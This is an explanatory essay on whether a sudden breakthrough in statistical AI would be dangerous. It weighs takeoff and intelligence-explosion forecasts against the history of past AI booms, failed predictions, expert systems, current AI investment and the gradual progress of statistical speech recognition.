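# Would a sudden breakthrough in statistical AI be dangerous? Past AI booms and the evidence on takeoff

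## What the forecast says and the terms it uses

Since the late 1950s, people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) have given versions of the same warning. In it, AI improves slowly while programmers have to write the rules that a program follows. Then machines that learn from data start to work very well, AI leaps ahead, and the leap puts people in danger.

Few writers have set out that whole chain in one place, but its parts are old. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine, and thought it might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. (Perceptrons were early learning machines.) A year later the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that machines work so fast that people may understand what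 a machine has done too late for criticism to help. Today the forecast is mostly about AI that does AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of AI company staff, officials, academics and forecasters, who broadly agreed that AI research could speed up explosively once AI does most of it, but disagreed widely about how likely that is.

The forecast combines three claims:

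- A breakthrough comes: methods that learn from data make AI far more capable than hand-written rules did.
- It is sudden: the gain arrives much faster than earlier progress would lead people to expect.
- It does harm: the consequences are dangerous.

Each of the three claims can be true while the others are false. Learning from data could transform AI over forty years without a sudden step. A sudden step could prove harmless because people keep the new system under control or give it little to act on. Slow progress can still do a lot of damage. Since the full forecast needs all three claims, it is less likely than any one of them. For example, someone who gives the breakthrough a 90% chance, suddenness 30% if the breakthrough comes, and serious harm 50% if both happen should give the full forecast about 14%. These numbers are invented, and they leave out harm from a gradual breakthrough,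 which the same person might well think more likely. The claims also need separate evidence. The success of today's language models is good evidence that the breakthrough came, but weak evidence that it was sudden or that it is dangerous. A smooth curve of progress is evidence against suddenness, but it doesn't show that anybody is safe.

### Symbolic and statistical methods

Symbolic methods use rules and facts that people write down, while statistical methods fit a program's behaviour to data. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the European Union's AI Act, make nearly the same distinction. Their symbolic example is an early medical diagnosis program that encodes doctors' knowledge, and one of their examples of learning from data is a spam filter. Symbolic methods led the field from the 1950s to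 the late 1980s, according to *What is deep learning*, a chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*. Brookings' *What is machine learning* describes machine learning, which relies on statistics, as by far the dominant approach today. Machine learning includes neural networks and the language models built on them.

Spam filtering is a good small example because Paul Graham tried both written rules and statistics, and published the numbers in *A Plan for Spam* (2002). He began with rules. One rule that flagged any message containing the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his good mail. Further rules helped less and less. After about six months, the last few percent of spam had become very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more innocent messages.

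Graham then tried statistics. The program counted how often each word occurred in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 good ones, and turned the counts into a probability for each word. Take a word that occurs 400 times in the spam and 20 times in the good mail. Graham doubled the counts for good mail, to make the filter cautious, so the two rates are 0.10 and 0.01, and the word's spam probability is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or 0.91. When a new message arrived, the program picked the fifteen words with probabilities furthest from 0.5 and combined them:

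$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15}}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15} + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}$$

The filter treated any email with a combined probability above 0.9 as spam. Evidence adds up quickly under this formula, so two words with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99 give 0.9997. The program used word counts to find which words matter, including some that Graham had never thought of. The code "ff0000", which makes text bright red on a web page, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word. The filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no good mail, but Graham had fitted it to his own mail and reported results only for that mail.

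Four years earlier, *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) had given a more general reason to switch. Spam changes, so somebody has to keep rewriting the rules, whereas a learning filter can adapt to new mail. The team's filter readily outperformed an existing set of rules. It learned from data how much weight to give each clue, but people supplied some of the clues. When the team added about 35 hand-picked phrases and 20 other hand-made clues, such as whether the sender had a university address, the share of junk caught rose from 94.3% to 98.3%.

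Whether such a filter was safe to use depended on what happened to the messages it blocked, as well as on how often it was right. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, tested one on 2,893 messages and confirmed that it was accurate. If a blocked sender got a request to send the message again, the filter was clearly worth having. If the system deleted blocked mail, and losing one good message was as bad as receiving 999 spams, the filter beat having no filter at only one precise setting, and the team judged it not safe enough.

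### The intelligence explosion

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, written in 1965 by I. J. Good, who had also written about perceptrons, describes a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Sahami and colleagues trace the simplifying assumption in their filter, that each word is independent evidence, to a book Good published the same year.

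The idea fits the forecast about statistical AI quite closely, since Good thought the first such machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He argued that human survival depends on building one early. The argument establishes that a feedback loop is possible. How fast the loop would run depends on how much harder each further improvement is to find, which is a question for mathematical models.

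### What "sudden" can mean

The word "sudden" covers both the shape of a curve and what the curve measures. People who argue about sudden progress often disagree about one when they think they are arguing about the other.

A discontinuity is a single step that delivers as much progress as many years at the earlier rate. The measure comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of jumps in the history of technology. The size of a jump is the gain divided by the earlier yearly rate, minus the number of years that passed. If a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining 2 units a year, and now reaches 800, the gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress. It took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large.

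The answer depends heavily on what counts as the earlier rate. For example, a score might start at 1 and double every year with no break. One observer might assume that progress is linear and treat the average yearly gain so far as the normal rate, while another assumes steady doubling.

| Year | Score | Gain in that year | Average yearly gain before it | Jump if progress is a straight line | Jump if progress is exponential |
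|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 2.3 | 2.4 years | none |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 186 | 10 years | none |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 27,594 | 18 years | none |

By year 12 the first observer sees a moderate discontinuity, and a slightly bigger one each year after that, although the process has never changed. Discontinuities that keep growing like this are a fair sign that the straight line was wrong. A real discontinuity in this series would be something like a rise from 2,048 to about 4 million within year 12. That is eleven doublings in one year, which puts the series ten years ahead of the forecast even for the observer who expected it to double every year.

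Real data can have the same problem. If earlier progress is treated as linear or exponential, the record tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest battleships made eleven jumps between 1637 and 1876, each equal to 10 to 100 years of progress. AI Impacts found that a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate keeps rising, leaves no jump of more than ten years. But choosing a curve after seeing the data can also hide a real jump. AI Impacts therefore uses judgement, and calls a jump robust only if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls well outside it.

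Fast continuous progress has no sudden jump, but it is fast enough to transform AI within a year or a few years. An intelligence explosion would probably count as this kind of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the one before, but could look much like one to people living through it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work that people can.) The blog Astral Codex Ten compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerous to ski down.

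Takeoff is the usual name for the transition from AI that is useful in some work to AI that far exceeds people in nearly all of it. Writers choose different start and end points for it, which makes their "fast" and "slow" hard to compare. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' summary of his scale, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) starts earlier, when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and stops when it could do all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to switch to AI and could do so within a year. Davidson starts there because he thinks the larger disagreement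 is about the years before AI reaches human level.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano contrasts a breakthrough in a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across the world. He thinks the second is more likely, because he expects somebody to build a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI first. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so a "slow" takeoff can involve faster world growth than any living person has seen.

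The curve may measure capability, which is what AI systems can do, or economic effect, which shows up in output, jobs or prices. Davidson warns that capability could grow explosively while economic output lags far behind because of bottlenecks elsewhere. Toner and colleagues describe a version of this in which AI research speeds up enormously inside a few companies and outsiders notice little until the resulting systems are put to use in the world.

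*A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that the reverse can also happen, with technology improving gradually and output surging late. Suppose that every product needs the same fixed mix of tasks, that AI does its share at no cost, and that people do the rest. If AI does half the tasks, each person's output can double. At 80% it can rise fivefold, at 90% tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold. If AI took over another ten percentage points of tasks every year, output would rise slowly for several years and then very fast at the end. Real economies are messier, but the example shows that a sudden rise in output does not prove a sudden rise in capability.

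Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* proposes a measure between the two. It is the amount of progress that physical technologies such as batteries and robots make in one calendar year, counted in years at the old human pace. Believers in a fast takeoff expect centuries' worth of progress within months of full automation. Those who expect a slow takeoff think AI must first automate the physical side of its own production, but they still expect an unrecognisable world within years. Many sceptics expect AI to speed up research modestly or just to keep it from slowing down.

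### Booms in money and attention

An AI boom is a period of sharply rising investment, attention and expectations, whether or not the technology meets those expectations. An AI winter is the collapse of funding and interest that may follow. Neither is a measure of capability. Symbolic methods were most popular during the boom of the 1980s, when companies built "expert systems" out of hand-written rules, but they had lost their leading place by the end of that decade. Spam filters, by contrast, have come to be regarded as AI. When Graham described a large improvement in them in 2002, the question was how much a program could do "short of AI", and the European Commission now uses a filter of that type as a textbook case of AI.

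A boom can also coincide with a real advance. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* finds that today's AI industry has inflated valuations but also clearly demonstrated abilities and substantial revenue. A crash in AI shares would therefore be poor evidence that AI had stopped improving, and record investment is poor evidence of a sudden advance.

### Evidence for each claim

The evidence on the breakthrough is mostly historical. It covers what people promised in earlier booms, what their methods could do, and how learned programs displaced hand-written ones. Suddenness is harder to judge and needs several kinds of evidence. These are the record of jumps in other technologies, which gives a base rate; mathematical models of the conditions under which a feedback loop speeds up; measurements of how AI capability has grown; and scored forecasts, which show whether experts expected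 that growth. The material on harm consists of incidents with systems already in use and arguments about whether speed adds to the danger. Toner and colleagues name two ways automated AI research might add to it: people would understand and control less of the research, and they would have less time to react to its results.

The workshop participants who expected acceleration and those who expected a plateau made different assumptions about how AI research works. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data on the automation of AI research might not settle their dispute over how sudden progress will be.

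## AI booms and failed predictions since 1956

AI has had at least two earlier booms, both of which collapsed, and some predictions from those years now look absurd. People therefore often reply to the forecast that they have heard it before, but the popular version of this history gets important parts wrong. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the old predictions and read them in context for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to discount new AI forecasts.

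### 1956 to 1973: predictions of human-level AI

AI became a field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and Muehlhauser puts the peak of AI hype between that year and 1973. Some of the first researchers thought that human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. Two of them, Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, made the best-known predictions. I. J. Good predicted dates for the intelligence explosion.

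| Year | Who | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | A computer will be world chess champion within 10 years | A computer first beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1959 | Good | A really useful artificial brain in roughly 13 to 30 years, followed by an intelligence explosion | Neither had happened by 1989 |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" | Had not happened when Minsky died in 2016 |
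| 1962 | Good | Explosive growth of science, led by machines, in about 1978 | Did not happen |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Still unsolved a generation later |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine between 1984 and 2004 | Did not happen |

Good's predictions are the closest to the forecast about statistical AI, and he kept moving their dates back. In 1959 his central guess was 20 years away, and by 1970 it was 24 years away. The reasoning behind his 1962 prediction shows how such guesses went wrong. Good thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine like a human baby would then cost many times more, but after that a "baby Newton" would need only a small percentage more money, and people could teach it to design its successor. He put the cost at about $500 million, give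 or take a factor of ten. Nobody had built the lizard-level machine, so Good was estimating the whole project from its later steps without knowing how long the hardest one would take.

Many early researchers believed that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought, because great chess players are intelligent. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, thirty years after Simon's deadline, it could do little else. The researchers also badly underestimated how much computing power they would need. In a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match people in fairly broad areas. A Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is about 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

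By 1967 Minsky could point to impressive programs that played games, learned to play games, worked on abstract mathematical problems and handled some ordinary language, though only on carefully simplified problems in narrow areas. The computer scientist Danny Hillis arrived at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1974 and found its AI lab growing explosively. A few years later the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that", because the methods did not seem to work on larger problems.

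AI funding fell in stages in the late 1960s and early 1970s. A US advisory committee reported in 1966 that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The US government then cancelled all its funding for machine translation. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks could not do certain things, and funding for neural networks fell to almost nothing. The bust therefore did the most damage to the line of research that later succeeded. In 1973 James Lighthill wrote a critical survey of AI for the British government, which used it to justify ending support for AI research in all but two universities. The US military's research agency, DARPA, also reduced its AI funding around then.

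Historians disagree about whether the 1970s were an AI winter. Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up. But the goal changed for nearly everyone. By the mid-1970s most researchers had realised that human-level AI would be very hard, and for a long time afterwards few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect.

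Some people were rightly skeptical at the time. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who later led the committee on machine translation, took part in the 1961 panel. After hearing Minsky's bets about what the IBM 704 would eventually do, he asked, "how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single part did a job that anyone could easily describe. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique in 1965. Muehlhauser expected to find it weak but judged it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He guesses that fifteen hours of reading and talking to optimists might have left him believing the hype, but that after more than forty hours of serious study he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce.

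Experts in the one survey from the period also disagreed much more than the famous predictions suggest. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the field when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later than that, so the median answer fell between 1992 and 2022. The first group was clearly wrong. The second group's time ran out in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, when AI could do far more than in 1972 but still fell well short of an adult in many ways. The largest group was right that it would take more than 50 years. Michie apparently did not ask how confident people were, so we can't tell whether the optimists thought their predictions were likely or unlikely to come true.

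### Two famous quotations

The most quoted prediction of the era is probably one that Minsky denied making. A 1970 *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months later. People still repeat the prediction partly because it describes a sudden takeoff so briefly.

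Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that nobody had demonstrated anything for Darrach. The article also gets simpler facts wrong. It misspells Shakey's name, gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald, and says the robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

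Minsky was not a cautious forecaster, even if his denial is accurate. His own 1967 prediction, shown in the table, was also wrong, though it allowed a generation rather than eight years. In the 1990s he recalled sharing the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who put an intelligent system "four to four hundred years" away, but Muehlhauser could find no trace of that remark before 1977.

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". The surrounding passage is about how people and machines would divide tasks. Simon expected people to still have work to do, because they would keep a comparative advantage in handling rough physical environments, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that the sentence predicted human-level AI. But a person who is worse than a machine at everything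 still has a comparative advantage in whatever they are least bad at, so Simon's expectation is compatible with human-level AI. Simon also said the sentence was about what would be technologically possible, and on that reading it was badly wrong.

### The expert-systems boom of the 1980s

The second boom, in expert systems, promised much less. These programs draw conclusions by applying hand-written rules to known facts. R1, the first commercial success, configured new computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development.

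Japan's government announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies set up a research consortium in response, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's survey. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Hardly anyone in this boom was predicting human-level AI soon. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual forecasts published from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power until it matched an estimate of the human brain's, and had little to do with expert systems. The boom's own promises were mainly commercial, but even these worried some insiders. In 1984, Minsky and fellow researcher Roger Schank argued that the systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques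 that cheaper computers had made practical. Researchers also coined the phrase "AI winter" near the top of the boom, several years before the winter came. Drew McDermott used it in 1984 when he opened a panel of senior researchers by warning that such a winter could follow if expectations stayed so high.

Ted Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026) gives the fullest account of why the expert systems boom ended. Expert systems were brittle, giving unreliable answers at or beyond the edge of what their rules covered. They had no common sense, coped badly with uncertain information, and could not learn, so people had to keep updating the rules as the world changed. Many also solved too small a part of the job. Diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's working time, so a program that diagnoses well saves the doctor little time.

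The businesses failed for related reasons. Several companies sold "shells", which were expert systems without the knowledge, for customers to fill with their own rules. But the main cost was turning experts' knowledge into rules, and customers still had to pay for that. None of the four leading companies still exists. Makers of specialised AI workstations, such as Symbolics, lost to general-purpose machines that had many more customers and cost far less. The Fifth Generation project's ten years ended during the AI winter that followed, which Senator dates from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s.

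Investors had seen a few systems work and assumed that building and maintaining the next thousand would be affordable. They were wrong, although R1's savings were real. The techniques survived, and rule processing became an ordinary feature of database software, where few people would call it AI.

### Collections of old predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. The most common kind put it 15 to 25 years in the future, which is close to the popular joke that it is always twenty years away. Experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, and both looked like the old predictions that had already failed. That is a good reason not to trust a date just because an expert gave it.

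This collection of forecasts is weaker evidence about what the field as a whole believed. Muehlhauser sorted a similar collection of 65 forecasts by source. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one person, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Those three groups account for 46 of the 65. The contractors who assembled the original collection worked with a research institute that one of those futurists had co-founded, so they probably collected the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. A search through the machine-learning community might have turned up quite different ones. People who expect nothing dramatic also have less reason to publish a date.

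### Robin Hanson's outside view

The economist Robin Hanson applies this history to the present by taking what forecasters call an outside view, which means setting aside the details of the new technology and asking how similar cases turned out. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he offers his own career as one of the cases. In 1983, as a graduate student in physics, he read about dramatic AI demonstrations and concluded that human-level AI must be near. He quit his studies and spent nine years in AI research. He says similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950.

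In December 2016, when deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) was already fashionable, Hanson's *This AI boom will also bust* made the argument with an analogy about pipes. An innovation that makes every pipe cheaper could be worth a great deal, because most of the value of pipes lies in the many small ones. One that improves only the largest pipes produces spectacular demonstrations but much smaller gains. Hanson thought deep learning was like an improvement to the largest pipes, because it needed a lot of data and skilled staff, while most firms had small prediction problems that simple statistics on carefully cleaned data could handle. He therefore expected many firms to waste money on deep learning when simple statistics would be cheaper and work better.

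In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that computers put about 47% of US jobs at risk, perhaps within a decade or two. Hanson reasoned that if deep learning were the start of a change that large, it should already be producing huge new revenue across many kinds of application. Instead, he heard that most attempts to use it produced less value than the old methods. He concluded that the technology could not remake the world economy in two decades, and that a boom based on such hopes "must soon bust".

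Ten years later, the bust predicted to come "soon" has not happened. The pipes analogy failed for a reason that one reader raised at the time, in a discussion of *This AI boom will also bust* on the forum LessWrong. The reader asked whether the boom would bust or be superseded by more general systems that needed less supervision and less data. Language models need far more data than the systems of 2016, but they are much more general. A small firm can use one without first collecting and cleaning its own data, so the technology has spread to the analogy's small pipes.

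The claim about the world economy is still open, since the two decades run until 2036. Hanson defends a version of it in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where GPT stands for "general purpose technology". Steam, electricity and personal computers took decades to have a wide economic effect because firms had to reorganise around them, and he expects the same of AI. One finding cited by Senator, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, gives this some support. But Hanson's argument is about how fast AI spreads through the economy, and is little evidence of how fast AI itself improves.

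In 2019 Hanson said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, perhaps several. He argued that the current boom looked like earlier ones from the outside, and that progress mostly comes in many small steps, so a sudden arrival was unlikely. He also argued that if the field needed sixty years to get halfway, it was unlikely to cover the other half in the next five. Experienced researchers, he added, pretty uniformly said that they were not close. A few years later he gave 2150 as his median date and was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years.

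Nobody can score that forecast until human-level AI arrives or the century passes, but it looks much worse than it did in 2019. One indicator that Hanson proposed now counts against it. This is the amount the world pays for AI relative to human work, which he described as very low and rising very slowly. It is still low, as the two largest AI companies had combined revenue of about $105 billion a year in August 2026, roughly a thousandth of world output. But it is no longer rising slowly, because that revenue had more than tripled since the start of the year. The argument from distance also needs a good estimate of where halfway is. The 1960s showed how poor experts' estimates of that can be, and they can err in either direction.

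Hanson's views also give little support to people who doubt that AI will ever bring rapid change. He expects human-level AI, once it costs no more to rent than a worker, to change the world more in five years than the previous three hundred years did. The economy might double every few months, because factories could then make everything needed to run more factories, including the workers. He disagrees with people who expect a takeoff soon mostly about when it will start and whether it will begin with a sudden advance in one place.

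### The present boom and the 1980s

Senator was an AI practitioner during the expert-systems boom and compares it with the boom in large language models, which is far bigger.

| | Expert systems | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in one year | about $1 billion (1985) | more than $252 billion (2024) |
| Source of the knowledge | experts, whose knowledge people wrote down as rules | text from the internet |
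| Specialised hardware | made in small amounts, mainly for research labs | made by some of the richest companies in the world |
| Papers at the main US AI conference with the technique in the title | 8 (1980), 9 (1982) | 2 (2023), 72 (2024), 264 (2025) |

Prices in the United States have roughly tripled since 1985, so the gap in investment is closer to 80-fold than 250-fold after inflation. The two investment figures probably don't measure exactly the same things, and the conference is far larger than it was. No reasonable adjustment would make the two booms similar in size.

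The row about knowledge matters more for whether history will repeat itself. Expert systems became too expensive because people had to write down and maintain all the knowledge the systems used. Language models learn from existing text, which removes most of that cost. Senator points out that nobody has curated this text, so some of what the models learn is wrong, and that people can hardly inspect what a model has learned. People could at least read the rules in expert systems. Other weaknesses have partly carried over, including unreliable answers and pilot projects in which people choose the technology first and then look for a problem to solve with it.

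Spending has grown a lot since 2024. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion for the year. Not all of this is for AI, but AI is driving the increase. It is also using up their cash. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year.

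Customers are spending far more on AI than they ever spent on expert systems. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Josh You and Bye (2026) add up the annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI and Anthropic. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. They note that a technology company with over $1 billion in revenue very rarely doubles it in a year.

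The autumn figures were weaker. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose to $17 billion but the company returned to an operating loss. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion of annualised revenue, the same as two months before and 20% below what it had hoped for. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in one quarter. Two months is a short time, and OpenAI may have lost some business to Anthropic.

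Investors have also become nervous. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, but shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell by almost 13% in a day after results missed expectations. Morgan Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, calls it the worst trading day in the company's history. Microsoft told analysts the same week that demand still exceeded supply. Paul Krugman (2026) reports in *After the Bubble Bursts* that by 8 November, shares in the big data-centre companies had fallen 27% from their peak and the cost of insuring AI companies' bonds against default had risen sharply.

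Senator describes three ways for a boom to end. In disillusionment, inflated expectations fail and funding disappears, as happened to expert systems. In realism, the boom deflates slowly while people learn what the technology is good for. In what he calls explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. (This term is broader than "intelligence explosion", which would presumably be one example.) He hopes for realism and thinks it far more likely than the extremes, but he does not rule out that larger versions of current models will reach human-level AI. Revenue figures don't yet show how this boom will end, but they do show that it has already delivered much more than the last one did.

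### Does past failure predict another failure?

The inference from earlier booms rests on very few cases, and people disagree on which to count. Muehlhauser and Senator describe two earlier waves, one up to about 1973 and one in the 1980s. In 2019 Hanson listed booms of concern about AI and automation in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. In a later essay, he tied enthusiasm for automation to stock-market booms that ended around 1929 (before anyone had built an electronic computer), 1973 and 2000.

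Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much so short a record can show. If $s$ out of $n$ earlier booms delivered what they promised, the rule puts the chance that the next one delivers at

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

By Laplace's rule of succession, two failed booms and no successes give the next boom a 1 in 4 chance of success, and three failures give it 1 in 5. The rule assumes that the booms are alike and that every success rate was equally plausible at the start, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But even a sceptic who accepts every case on the list should put the chance that the present boom succeeds at roughly 20% or 25%, which is high for a transformation this large.

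The two booms also differed in what they promised. Only the one before 1973 featured prominent promises of human-level AI, and counting that failure alone gives a chance of 1 in 3. Investors in the 1980s were betting on commercial software, so their losses are weak evidence about whether machines can match people in general. Both booms also relied mainly on symbolic methods. They stalled because they depended on hand-written knowledge and had far too little computing power, the obstacles that learning from data on much larger computers has done most to overcome.

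Counting failures also reveals little about how close human-level AI is. If it ever arrives, every earlier boom will have fallen short, so people would see a record of nothing but failures whether success was near or centuries away. The record does count strongly against anyone who was confident of an early date. It also supports the part of Hanson's argument that says impressive demonstrations are poor evidence that human-level AI is close, since they have misled capable people several times. The case for the present boom has to rest on other evidence, such as broad use, paying customers and measured performance on real work.

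The history of other technologies suggests that an investment bust would not necessarily mean AI had stalled. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) notes that American railway companies borrowed and built too much, and that their bankruptcies brought on the financial panic of 1873. Investors in internet companies lost heavily in 2000. Both technologies still became foundations of the economy. EconoFact distinguishes a bust in which the technology disappoints from one in which it works well but competition keeps prices and profits down. In the second kind, AI could keep improving while its investors lost their money. Krugman makes a similar distinction, and doubts that the companies now building data centres will capture enough of AI's benefits to cover their spending.

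A funding bust could slow AI down, because today's methods depend on expensive computers in a way that symbolic methods never did. If progress slowed after funding fell, the slowdown might only show that companies could no longer afford the computers. It would be better evidence of a stall if AI's measured abilities flattened while companies were still spending freely. In the 1970s and 1980s, the technical limits appeared first, and researchers were discussing them openly before most of the money left.

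## How statistical learning replaced hand-written rules

In the 1980s, while expert-systems companies were still growing, researchers in a few other fields began to give up on hand-written rules. Over the next thirty years, programs fitted to data became the main approach in speech recognition, translation, image recognition and eventually most of AI. The breakthrough the forecast describes has therefore already happened, and we can check whether it was sudden. Error rates mostly fell over years or decades, while researchers' opinions and the products people could use changed much faster.

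### Speech recognition

In 1971 a study group under the AI researcher Allen Newell recommended giving speech recognisers many more sources of knowledge, at six levels from raw sound up to meaning. The US military's research agency funded a project to try it. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, co-written by the project veterans Raj Reddy and James Baker, says people expected that using the higher levels might require significant breakthroughs in AI. Most teams relied on stored templates and hand-written rules, but Baker's system, Dragon, used statistics.

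IBM started a speech group in 1972 and put it under Frederick Jelinek, who came from information theory and not from linguistics. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, gives the formula the group used. Given a recorded sound $A$, the recogniser picks the word sequence $W$ that maximises

$$P(W) \times P(A \mid W)$$

The first factor is how likely anyone is to say those words. The second is how likely the words are to produce that sound. Suppose a recording fits "a bowl of I scream" one and a half times as well as "a bowl of ice cream", but people say "a bowl of ice cream" a thousand times as often. "A bowl of ice cream" is then about 670 times as likely to be the right transcription, and the program can calculate this without any rule about food or grammar.

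IBM's group called the first factor the "language model", a term still used today. They estimated it by counting how often each word followed the two words before it in a large body of text. Many valid three-word sequences never occur in any given text, and giving them a probability of zero would guarantee a mistake whenever someone said one, so the group mixed in the counts for pairs and single words. For the second factor they used hidden Markov models, which treat a spoken word as a series of unseen states, each with its own probabilities of producing various sounds. They estimated those probabilities from recordings of people reading known sentences.

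Jelinek's team expected linguistics to help. They were "sure" that a proper grammar would beat crude word counts, and paid for a large collection of hand-parsed sentences to build one from. They also hoped that knowing the parts of speech of the preceding words would help the language model, but it did not.

By 1984 IBM had a working dictation system with a 5,000-word vocabulary. *Real-Time, Isolated-Word, Speech Recognition System for Dictation Transcription* (1984) reports that it got more than 94% of words right for five speakers who paused between words. Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues described a 20,000-word version in *Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer* (1987). Ordinary conversation was much harder to transcribe. The standard test for it is Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers.

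| Year | Words wrong on Switchboard | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% | hidden Markov models |
| 2000 | 19.3% | hidden Markov models |
| 2004 | 15.2% | hidden Markov models |
| early 2010s | 12–14% | neural networks added, in simpler systems |
| 2015 | 8.0% | several neural networks combined |
| 2016 | 5.8% | several neural networks combined |

*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gives the figures up to 2015. The test recordings were not the same in every year, so small differences mean little. Still, errors fell by about 15% a year in the late 1990s and only about 6% a year from 2000 to 2004. Neural networks sped up progress again. The first successful versions kept much of the older work, replacing just one component of a hidden Markov system.

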